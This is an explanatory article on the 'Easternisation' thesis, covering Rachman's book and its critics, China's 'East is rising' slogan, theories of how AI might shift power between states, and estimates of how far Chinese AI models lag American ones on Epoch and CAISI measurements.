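# The "Easternisation" thesis: AI and a shift of global power toward China

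## What is the Easternisation thesis, and where does it come from?

Easternisation is a shift of global economic, military and political power from the West to Asia. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the Easternisation thesis holds that AI development contributes to this shift, and that China gains the most from it. Some researchers who study threats to humanity's long-term survival add that the shift, or mere belief in it, could make war between great powers more likely and weaken work on AI safety. The opposing view is that AI strengthens the United States, and so slows or reverses any shift toward Asia.

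Gideon Rachman, chief foreign affairs commentator of the Financial Times, used "Easternisation" as the title of a 2016 book. Chinese leaders had their own slogan about a rising East and a declining West. AI became part of the thesis in a 2022 conference paper on existential risk, which used the word without citing Rachman.

### Rachman's argument and its critics

Rachman claims that about five hundred years of Western domination are ending. In the Carnegie Council's *Easternization* (2017), a talk on the book, he dated the start of this period to the late 1400s, with Columbus and Vasco da Gama, and treated American primacy after the Second World War as a later stage of it. He attributes its end to Asian growth, which started in Japan in the 1950s and spread to South Korea and Southeast Asia over the next two decades. Rachman sees the decisive moment as the spread of this growth to China and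 India, which each have more than a billion people. China began to open its economy in 1978, and India followed in 1991. By 2014 the International Monetary Fund ranked China as the world's largest economy by purchasing power, a measure that corrects for differences in local prices, and three of the four largest economies were Asian.

On this account, growth becomes power mostly through markets and money. China had become the largest market for vehicles, smartphones and oil, and a senior Brazilian official told Rachman that Brazil no longer looked first to Washington. Speaking to Nicholas Gordon in *Easternization*, Rachman added that Beijing is unusually blunt about turning investment on or off according to how a government behaves, such as whether its leaders meet the Dalai Lama. He also argued that America is powerful partly because people think it is. When Barack Obama did not enforce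 his "red line" over Syria, Rachman thought it was a minor embarrassment, but over the next couple of years he heard people in other capitals cite it as a sign of American decline.

The Australian Book Review's *Easternization* summarises the book as arguing that high growth allows Asian states to erode Western dominance in military affairs, diplomacy and technology. The AI version of the thesis treats a technology as one of the causes of the shift in power, rather than as an area where growth helps Asian states catch up. Even good evidence that growth has brought Asian states more influence therefore doesn't prove the AI version.

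Rachman warned against determinism and expected China to face a political or economic crisis at some point. He thought such a crisis would not end China's rise, just as the Civil War did not end America's.

Several reviewers found it unclear whose rise the book was about. David Fettling, in *David Fettling reviews Easternization*, complained that Rachman "cannot quite decide" between the rise of several Asian nations and the rise of China. According to the blurb, the book covers several powers, but about 150 pages in, Rachman concedes that he has been writing about the Chinese challenge. His chapter on Southeast Asia treats the region as a zone for Chinese power to expand into. The chapter on Japan is odder still. It apparently counts Japan's economic malaise as evidence for Easternisation because Japan belongs to a Western-led set of alliances. Oliver Stuenkel, in *Easternisation*, thought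 a title such as "China's Return to the Center" might have suited the contents better. By contrast, Prospect's *Easternisation* described it as a book about strains in the whole world order, with three chapters in which Beijing barely appears.

Rachman's remarks support reading Easternisation either as the rise of several strong Asian states or as a shift to Chinese predominance. In the Carnegie Council talk he placed China at the centre of the story, but when answering questions afterwards he called it a big mistake to see only a struggle between two countries. He told Gordon that there is no single "East", and that China's rise perhaps challenges India and Japan more than it does the United States. The ambiguity matters because a large Indian or Japanese advance in AI would be evidence for the first reading and against the second.

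Jessica Mathews (2017), in *Can China Replace the West?*, made a more basic objection. She accepted that Asia's economic rise was extraordinary but denied that it amounted to Easternisation. She argued that Western influence rested not only on wealth and arms but also on open governments, a readiness to build institutions, and contributions to the security and growth of other countries, all of which are weak or absent in Asia. She concluded that Easternisation was "neither here nor coming soon". Rachman replied, in the interview with Gordon, that this was a characteristic Western denial, and paraphrased Mathews as believing that Western dominance would go on forever. That paraphrase is much stronger than her sentence, which concerns the present and the near future. His reply also leaves open her question of whether a country that becomes rich and well armed thereby gains the kind of influence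 the West has had. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016) had already raised the related objections that the East does not exist as an idea to set against the West, and that Asia is in any case re-emerging, since China and India had the world's largest economies at the turn of the nineteenth century.

### "The East is rising and the West is declining"

The China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, which surveys Chinese sources, traces this slogan to a 2012 appearance in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. For some years it referred to economic weight shifting from developed to developing countries. From late 2016, Chinese scholars widened it to cover the balance of power among major countries. Global Voices (2025) dates Xi Jinping's first use of it to a party meeting in October 2020. By the following March it had become a common refrain among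 officials, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's officials play up 'rise of the East, decline of the West'*.

For a while, outsiders knew Xi's words only second-hand. The Japan Times (2021) took them from a speech in which a county official in north-west China recounted what Xi had said, and the China Leadership Monitor survey from the same year found no open source that quoted Xi directly and unambiguously. Direct quotations have since appeared. Xin Xiangyang's *Chinese Modernization and the "Rise of the East"* quotes Xi using the phrase to younger officials in March 2022 and to the party's senior ranks in February 2023. The party journal *Qiushi* published the 2023 speech on 1 January 2025.

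Xi attached a warning to the slogan from early on. According to the county official, Xi told cadres not to count out China's competitors, above all the United States, which he called the biggest threat to China's development and security. He also granted that in many ways the West was still strong and the East still weak. The slogan therefore describes a direction of change and is compatible with a long American lead. Le Yucheng, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said in July 2021 that the United States was still the most powerful country and would remain so for a long time. Below the level of senior officials, Chinese opinion is divided, according to the China Leadership Monitor survey, and some scholars doubt that America is in lasting decline. One of them, a former vice dean of China Foreign Affairs University, argued that such a decline would be unlikely to benefit China.

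Xi gives moral and political causes for the "Western predicament". In the official English text of his 2023 speech, in *Chinese Modernization* (Xi, 2026), he blames it on a failure to restrain the greed of capital and on spiritual impoverishment. Xin, a party theorist, separates the slogan from geography entirely. His "East" includes Latin America and Africa, with China as leader, and his "West" is the G7 group of rich democracies and the countries subordinate to it. States may change sides. He treats Western recoveries as short-term rebounds that do not alter the law of history. It is hard to imagine what could refute such a forecast. Xi said in 2022 that the contrast between East and West had strengthened officials' convictions, and the slogan is better evidence of what the party wants its members to believe than of where power lies.

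Belief in the shift has also spread outside the party. Global Voices reported that in early 2025, overseas Chinese critics of the government took up the phrase, several of them bitterly, after Donald Trump shut down the American foreign aid agency and threatened to leave NATO. Their reason was American foreign policy, not AI.

### How the word reached the study of AI risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI systems already in use, or close to it, could endanger humanity's future even if no machine reaches human-level general intelligence. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, they define an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. An existential risk factor is a condition that makes such a catastrophe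 more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten the species but could push the combatants to use or develop nuclear and biological weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss Easternisation in section 3.1 of their paper, which covers how AI may disturb relations between states. They begin with a warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that America's technological predominance is under threat. They then note that China's economy has doubled in size about every eight years since 1979, and that in 2017 China published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, its central document on targets for AI. They regard the plan as a considerable step toward the position China wants as a global technology superpower. People have interpreted this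 rise in the technological capabilities of "China and other Asian nations", they write, as a broader movement of Easternisation, and they quote the writer Parag Khanna's claim that the world "is being irreversibly Asianized".

This is weak support for a claim about AI and power. The growth figure covers four decades, and AI had little economic weight anywhere for most of that time, so the figure cannot show that AI had any effect. The plan shows only what a government wanted to achieve, and Khanna's line is another author's judgement about Asia in general. Together they show a country growing richer and more ambitious in technology, but not that AI is shifting the balance of power between states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, however, present Easternisation as an interpretation that others have made, and the more important half of their argument does not depend on it being correct.

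Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe two routes from Easternisation to danger. In one, the shift is bad in itself. They quote the AI Now Institute, a research group, which observed that calls to "beat" China commonly rest on the nationalist assumption that the United States would build better values into its AI, while China's authoritarian government would bring about a more dystopian technological future. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call this view Euro- and US-centric. They reason that anyone who holds it could argue that some versions of that future, however unlikely, would amount to an existential catastrophe. This is true almost by definition, since a permanent dystopia already counts as one. The argument then depends on how probable such a future is, and on whether Chinese leadership in AI would make it more likely.

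On the other route, the harm comes from fear. The belief that power is moving East feeds a sense that the leading technological states are in an arms race. Rivalry then makes it harder for governments to cooperate, on AI and on other issues, gives developers a reason to skip safety precautions, and creates pressure to invest in deliberately harmful systems such as lethal autonomous weapons. The paper describes an "AI cold war" as conceivable in the coming decades, with a higher chance of armed conflict and less money and attention for other dangers. It adds that an arms race between two nuclear states would raise the probability of a first strike if it turned military, and that tension might tempt some governments to pursue advanced biological weapons. If developers were still skipping safety precautions when somebody built a general intelligence, putting that system into use could be catastrophic.

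None of these steps requires China to be overtaking anyone. The public claim that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them must win, known as a race narrative, could do this harm even if it is false. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that some of the trends are already emerging, but they do not measure them. Whether rivalry has reduced safety work is a separate empirical question.

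This position paper maps causal pathways without estimating probabilities. The authors leave numerical estimates to future work, which they expect to be difficult and speculative. They single out relations between states as especially important for research, because tension there bears on five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram. But counting the arrows in a diagram reveals little about the size of any effect, and the authors call their conclusions "highly uncertain".

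### Four claims in one

The thesis is easier to test in pieces, because evidence for one part of it often passes for evidence for another. It combines four claims:

1. China is gaining on the United States in AI.
2. Gains in AI become national power.
3. Global power is in fact moving toward China.
4. That movement, or the belief in it, affects international stability and AI safety.

Whether China is gaining depends a good deal on what one measures. One can compare countries' frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given date), their compute (the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models), or their open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). A country might lead in open-weight models, and win users around the world with them, while its best system trails the frontier and its developers are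 short of chips.

Power between rivals depends on what each state can do compared with the other, so AI would move power toward China only if China got more out of it than the United States did. If AI made both economies a tenth larger, both countries would be richer, but the ratio between their economies would not change.

Some of these claims can also be true while others are false. Power may be moving toward China because of its factories and trade, with no contribution from AI, which would be close to the world Rachman described. China could catch up in frontier models but gain little from it if American firms and armed forces used the technology better. American alarm about Chinese AI could do harm even if the balance of power never changed.

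The opposite forecast, that an American lead in AI will preserve American primacy, also depends on gains in AI becoming national power. If they do so only weakly or slowly, AI gives little support to either forecast, whichever country has the better models.

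## How could a new technology move power from one country to another?

In an imaginary example, country A produces 100 units a year and grows by 2%, while country B produces 65 and grows by 4.5%. B's output rises by about 2.45% a year relative to A's, so B catches up in log(100/65) divided by log(1.045/1.02), or about 18 years. If AI can raise growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, or give a one-time boost to output, the catch-up date depends on whether A, B or both benefit.

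| What AI does | Years until B catches up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 |
| Adds 1.5 points to both countries' growth | 18.0 |
| Adds 1.5 points to B's growth alone | 11.2 |
| Adds 1.5 points to A's growth alone | 44.8 |
| Adds 1.5 points to A's growth now, and to B's ten years later | 24.0 |
| Raises A's output by 10% once, with no change in growth | 21.7 |

When both countries gain equally, the date B catches up hardly changes, although after 18 years each is about 30% richer than it would have been without AI. If A gained 2.5 points or more and B gained nothing, B would never catch up. A smaller advantage, such as a ten-year head start for A, delays B by only about six years.

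A theory of how AI shifts power between countries has to explain why one country would gain more than another. One theory is that the country that invents the technology gains most, and another is that the country that uses it most widely does. A third is that sufficiently advanced AI would favour whichever economy, or group of economies, was already largest.

### Invention or diffusion

According to the leading-sector account, a country gains power by inventing a new industry and keeping it to itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who writes that great powers have historically become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A new industry grows fastest in its early years, when the inventing country has few competitors. That country's firms charge high prices and sell to the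 whole world, and its government can tax the proceeds and buy the newest weapons first. The advantage fades as other countries learn to copy the industry. The usual examples are textiles and steam engines in the first industrial revolution, and chemicals and electricity in the second.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, thinks this account focuses on the wrong stage. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Such a technology, like electricity, is useful in many industries and keeps improving for decades. Its benefits arrive late because firms must first reorganise their work around it and find people who can run it. This spread, called diffusion, therefore depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few outstanding laboratories.

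Ding tests the two accounts against the record of three historical cases. The accounts differ on when the economic gains should appear, whether the rising country should be ahead in invention or in adoption, and how many industries should benefit.

The first case is Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution. Ding attributes it to iron machinery rather than to cotton and steam, the older explanation. This machinery mechanised one trade after another over several decades. France had excellent scientists and inventors, but Britain had more mechanics who could build a machine, repair it and adapt it to a different trade.

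In the second case, the United States overtook Britain in productivity between about 1870 and the First World War. Germany was the leading innovator in chemicals and had stronger science than the United States, so American success is hard to explain with a theory based on invention. Ding attributes it to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through a wide range of American manufacturing, and to a growing profession of mechanical engineers who knew how to use them.

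The last case is Japan, which many people in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States. By then, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and led the market for memory chips, so the leading-sector account supported that expectation. But American firms used computers across more of the economy, American universities trained more software engineers, and the United States kept its lead. Ding also compares many countries statistically and finds that better software-engineering education is linked to wider use of computers.

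Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the two accounts predict different outcomes there, while in the other two cases they mostly explain the same outcome differently. But it is only one case, and Japan had other problems. Its stock and property markets crashed at the start of the 1990s, and its workforce later began to shrink. Either might explain much of its failure to overtake the United States, regardless of what happened with computers.

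In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said that his book tries to explain how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made Britain the leader in productivity. He said it doesn't try to explain in full why Britain became a great power. The theory therefore predicts which country would benefit if AI drove a change in economic leadership, but it doesn't show that AI will do so.

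A country can also be powerful without being very productive. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) points out that the Soviet Union's output per person never exceeded 37% of the American level, and that its total output peaked at about 44%. Yet early in the Cold War it led the world in several sciences and produced first-rate nuclear and space technology, which its leaders funded by depriving the population of consumer goods, and it sustained a rivalry with the United States for decades. This makes it hard to extend Ding's theory from economic leadership to power in general, because a state that spreads technology badly can still be a formidable military rival if it masters the few technologies that matter most for war.

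The two accounts make different evidence about AI relevant. On the leading-sector account, power moves to the country whose firms build the best models and chips and keep others from matching them, and the shift should start within years. Export controls (government limits on selling goods abroad) make good sense on this view because they prolong a monopoly. A firm that releases an open-weight model gives part of that monopoly away.

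On the diffusion account, a country gains power by using AI well in its hospitals, factories and local governments, which it could do with models invented elsewhere. A few months' lead at the frontier matters little by itself. An open-weight release might therefore help the country that publishes it, if its own firms adopt the model fastest, or it might help a rival with more engineers. Export controls would matter mainly by leaving firms short of chips to run models on. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, it is too early to tell from the economic statistics of 2026 which country is winning. AI may spread faster, since much of it reaches users as software over existing networks, but reorganising the work of a hospital or a ministry is still slow.

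### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In the opening example, AI left the balance almost unchanged when both countries gained equally. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the balance could shift even then. Its publisher, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calls the essay speculative. The essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, and machines that can do physical work.

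Today economic growth is roughly exponential, so equal growth rates preserve the ratio between two economies. AGI might change this because a country could spend its output on AI systems and robots that add to its labour. The new labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

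A larger economy can pull further ahead of a smaller one even when both have the same AI. In this example, countries A and B each grow at a rate of k times their output, with k set at 0.0002. A starts with an output of 100, so it grows at 2% a year at first, and B starts with 65. After 25 years A has reached 200 and B about 96, or 48% of A. After 45 years A is at 1,000 and B at about 157, or 16%. The equation eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it should be read as describing a period of acceleration before physical limits take hold. For the leader to end up with nearly all of world output, growth would have to become extremely fast, with output doubling every couple of years.

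Forethought concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. It also considers four objections that apply even if growth does accelerate.

The first factor is trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as a unit, so the size of the bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to pull away alone, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Forethought thinks an AI leader might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That figure works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, taking it from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter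 would be more than the whole world's output. The essay also treats China as a possible leader, especially if advanced AI requires a huge industrial build-out.

The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips involves many steps in many countries, and if the United States were cut off from the Dutch firm ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that a rupture would hurt everyone. If all countries lost two thirds of their output for a while, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and the mere possibility of a rupture would let it bargain for better terms. This assumes that every country would lose the same proportion, but a country that depended on imports for a crucial step could easily lose more than its rivals.

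Forethought finds the third objection, copying by rivals, the hardest to answer. Followers can imitate the leader's discoveries, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. Forethought cites the recent example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. When OpenAI announced it, the company published a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing per question, and that alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, or buy a robot and take it apart.

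American companies would have strong reasons to help this happen. AGI would give them abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. The companies would compete to sell their AI's services abroad, and an American AI might instruct workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that benefit its own firms and make the country richer. According to the essay, a small group that had seized power might do so. An alliance of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output, might also do so if it extended the present controls on chips to cut off authoritarian states.

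The fourth objection is that such a coalition would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners combined to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to combine at all. Forethought doubts that this would stop an alliance united by ideology, or a single country whose government could keep its regions from breaking away.

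A country that took control of the solar system's resources would also dominate economically, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, but even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent.

The essay deliberately leaves out whether other states would use force to stop one country from becoming dominant. This is a large omission, because the leading country would spend years becoming overwhelmingly strong in full view of countries that have nuclear weapons. The economic argument also has a weakness, because it requires the leader to restrain its own companies for as long as the race lasts. The argument supports a claim about blocs more readily than one about countries. On current figures, the American bloc is best placed to gain such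 a lead, so the argument supports the view that AI preserves Western power more than it supports the Easternisation thesis.

In *AI and Geopolitics*, published by RAND, an American research organisation, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued that nations could gain or lose power depending on how they harness and manage AI. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) set out eight scenarios, three of which Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises. In "The New '90s", a few centralised efforts develop AGI, and the United States pulls ahead of other countries. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. The first two scenarios differ in how widely the ability to build AGI spreads, which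 is also what Forethought finds hardest to predict. Scenarios can show what would follow from an assumption, but judging how likely the assumption is requires separate evidence, and there is little of it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has had comparatively little rigorous study.

### Measuring power

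Scholars disagree about whether power means getting the outcomes one wants or having the resources to get them. Most comparisons count resources, which are easier to measure, so they leave out much of what Jessica Mathews meant when she said that the West's influence had not come from wealth and arms alone.

The simplest measure is total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), but China's rank depends on how its output is converted into dollars. At market exchange rates, China's economy is the second largest in the world. Adjusted for local prices, or purchasing power, it already ranked first in 2014 and was 130% of the size of the American economy in the 2023 data that Lind uses. The purchasing-power figure is the better guide to how many soldiers or engineers a government can pay at home, and the market-rate figure to how many foreign chips it can buy. The choice also affects the outgrowing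 argument. Forethought calls the United States the world's biggest economy, which is true only at market rates.

Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects to all such gross figures because a populous country may produce a great deal but use most of it to feed, police and care for its own people. He would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets, but nobody keeps such accounts for whole nations, so he approximates the result by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. On this measure China has only 36% of American economic power, according to Lind's update of his figures, although China is well ahead in gross terms on the same data.

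Composite indices combine several kinds of resources. The best known, the Composite Index of National Capability, covers total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending, and China ranks first on it. But the index mainly measures quantity and takes little account of technical sophistication, and some of its past results are hard to believe. Lind notes that it shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, while Soviet technology was falling further behind, and puts China near parity with the United States in the 1980s.

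None of these measures includes AI directly. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose one that does, modeled on how analysts compare air forces by generations of aircraft. They would measure a country's total computing capacity and count its frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. The scheme is still qualitative, and they assume that AI is becoming an instrument of national power. A high score would show that a country has a lot of AI, but not whether it can do anything with it that its rivals can't.

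Lind asks how much power a state needs to be a great power at all. She took the countries that historians and political scientists agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and calculated each one's resources, decade by decade, as a share of the leading state's. The median great power had 27% of the leader's GDP, but only 15% of its power on Beckley's measure. China's 36% on that measure is more than twice the historical median. She concludes that "catching up" is the wrong test, because states well short of parity have repeatedly fought and competed with the leader. Her thresholds depend on scholars' opinions about which states were great powers, and those scholars presumably considered the size of economies, which may be part of why GDP performs so well in her tests. However, the long record of weaker challengers does not depend on the exact threshold.

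Beckley's measure also responds more strongly to AI than GDP does. With a fixed population, it rises with the square of GDP, so an AI boom that raised a country's GDP by 10% would raise its score by 21%. Widespread adoption at home, which Ding emphasises, would therefore raise the score by about twice the percentage that it raised GDP.

When country B catches up with country A depends on how power is measured. Suppose B has four times A's population, roughly China's ratio to the United States, and that both populations stay constant. Without AI, B matches A's total output after 18 years. On Beckley's measure, B draws level only when its output is twice A's, after about 46 years. But it passes 15% of A's score, the level of Lind's median great power, after seven years. For someone worried about a dangerous rivalry, the seventh year is the one to watch, long before B overtakes A on either measure.

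## How far behind the best American AI systems are the Chinese ones?

In late 2026 the best publicly available Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. Researchers call this the capability lag, meaning the time between one country first reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about four months to nearly nine, depending on the model and the test.

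Three measurements have shaped the debate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese systems lagged American ones by an average of seven months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, found a similar lag of about eight months for one prominent Chinese model. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reported a gap of only 2.7%, but this is a difference in performance rather than time.

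### What a gap of 2.7% means

The Stanford figure comes from a leaderboard on which users see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. The leaderboard converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The top American model led the top Chinese model by 39 points, which implies that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

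The 2.7% figure is the 39-point gap divided by a score of roughly 1,450. But the size of an Elo score is arbitrary, because only the differences between scores predict how often one model beats another. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to almost 9%, but the American model would still win 56% of the time in both cases.

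The 56% is informative, but it measures voters' preferences. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by style, and a large difference on hard tasks might hardly show. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It was the first Chinese model to do so, although broader tests placed it months behind the frontier.

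Percentage gaps in benchmark scores have a similar problem. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American lead had shrunk from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in September. The last figure followed the release of V4.1 Flash by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model therefore missed 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test were rising. Scores also reveal less of the difference between leading models as those models approach the maximum score.

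### Dating the lag with Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. (This includes models from Google DeepMind, which its data list as both American and British.)

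Epoch calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

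For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.60. The first American models to score higher were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both released on 16 April 2025, so the lag was seven and a half months.

A second method converts the difference in points into time. When V3.2 came out, the leading American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.99, which was 9.39 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it rises 9.39 points in about eight months, which is close to the first method's answer.

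Both estimates are less precise than they look. The confidence interval for V3.2's score ran from 140.97 to 147.18, a range equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. Even if Gemini's score were exact, the lag by the second method could be anything from 5.8 to 11.2 months. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. By September 2026 it had raised V3.2's score to 146.47, which cuts the second method's estimate to 5.6 months, but o3 is still the first American model to score above V3.2.

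The table shows the results of both methods for several Chinese models, using Epoch's scores from September 2026. The American model must score at least as high as the Chinese one, without the one-point tolerance.

| Chinese model | Released | First American model to match it | Lag by date (months) | Lag by points (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
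| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The estimated lag depends a good deal on which Chinese model is used. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days apart, but one implies a lag of five months and the other more than eight. Small differences in release timing also affect the estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before V4 Pro appeared, which added nearly three months to V4 Pro's lag in points.

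These figures also measure China's lag at its low points, because it shrinks on the day a strong new Chinese model appears and then grows until the next one. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, about seven months behind. A day later Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months, so the choice of day that week could have supported either the claim that China was catching up or the claim that it wasn't.

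Even the rule for calling two models equal can change the estimated gap by months. In a study of open-weight models from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found that they trailed closed ones by an average of four months. It used a generous test, counting an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When it required a higher central score, the average rose to six months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these averages roughly estimate the Chinese lag.

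### CAISI's nine tests

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was comparable to American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's scores show.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
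|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrites software tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% |
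| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 percentage points on the first three tests and by four on the other six. The mathematics tests can't distinguish the models because both answer nearly every question correctly. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are also not public, so developers have had much less chance to train on the questions or tune their models to them. If a model does well on well-known public tests and worse on unfamiliar ones, the public scores probably overstate its general ability.

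CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that were given different sets of tests. CAISI estimated the abilities using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, then converted them to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

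V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. That is a much bigger difference than winning 56% of users' votes, though the two scales measure different things.

CAISI's result is open to several objections. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the office, has a political stake in the answer. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, its press release quoted him as saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can't rerun a test that isn't public. CAISI built two of the three tests with the widest gaps, and it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. It also gives each of five subject areas equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test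 each. Applied to these nine tests, that rule puts half the total weight on the three where V4 Pro did worst.

Still, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. Some of its findings favour China. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than an American equivalent. The strongest evidence for the eight-month estimate is that Epoch, which does not answer to a government, also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5.

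But the eight-month lag was for only one model, V4 Pro. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, while Epoch's central estimates put Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, both already released, slightly higher. CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, which was released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. The published results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of tests.

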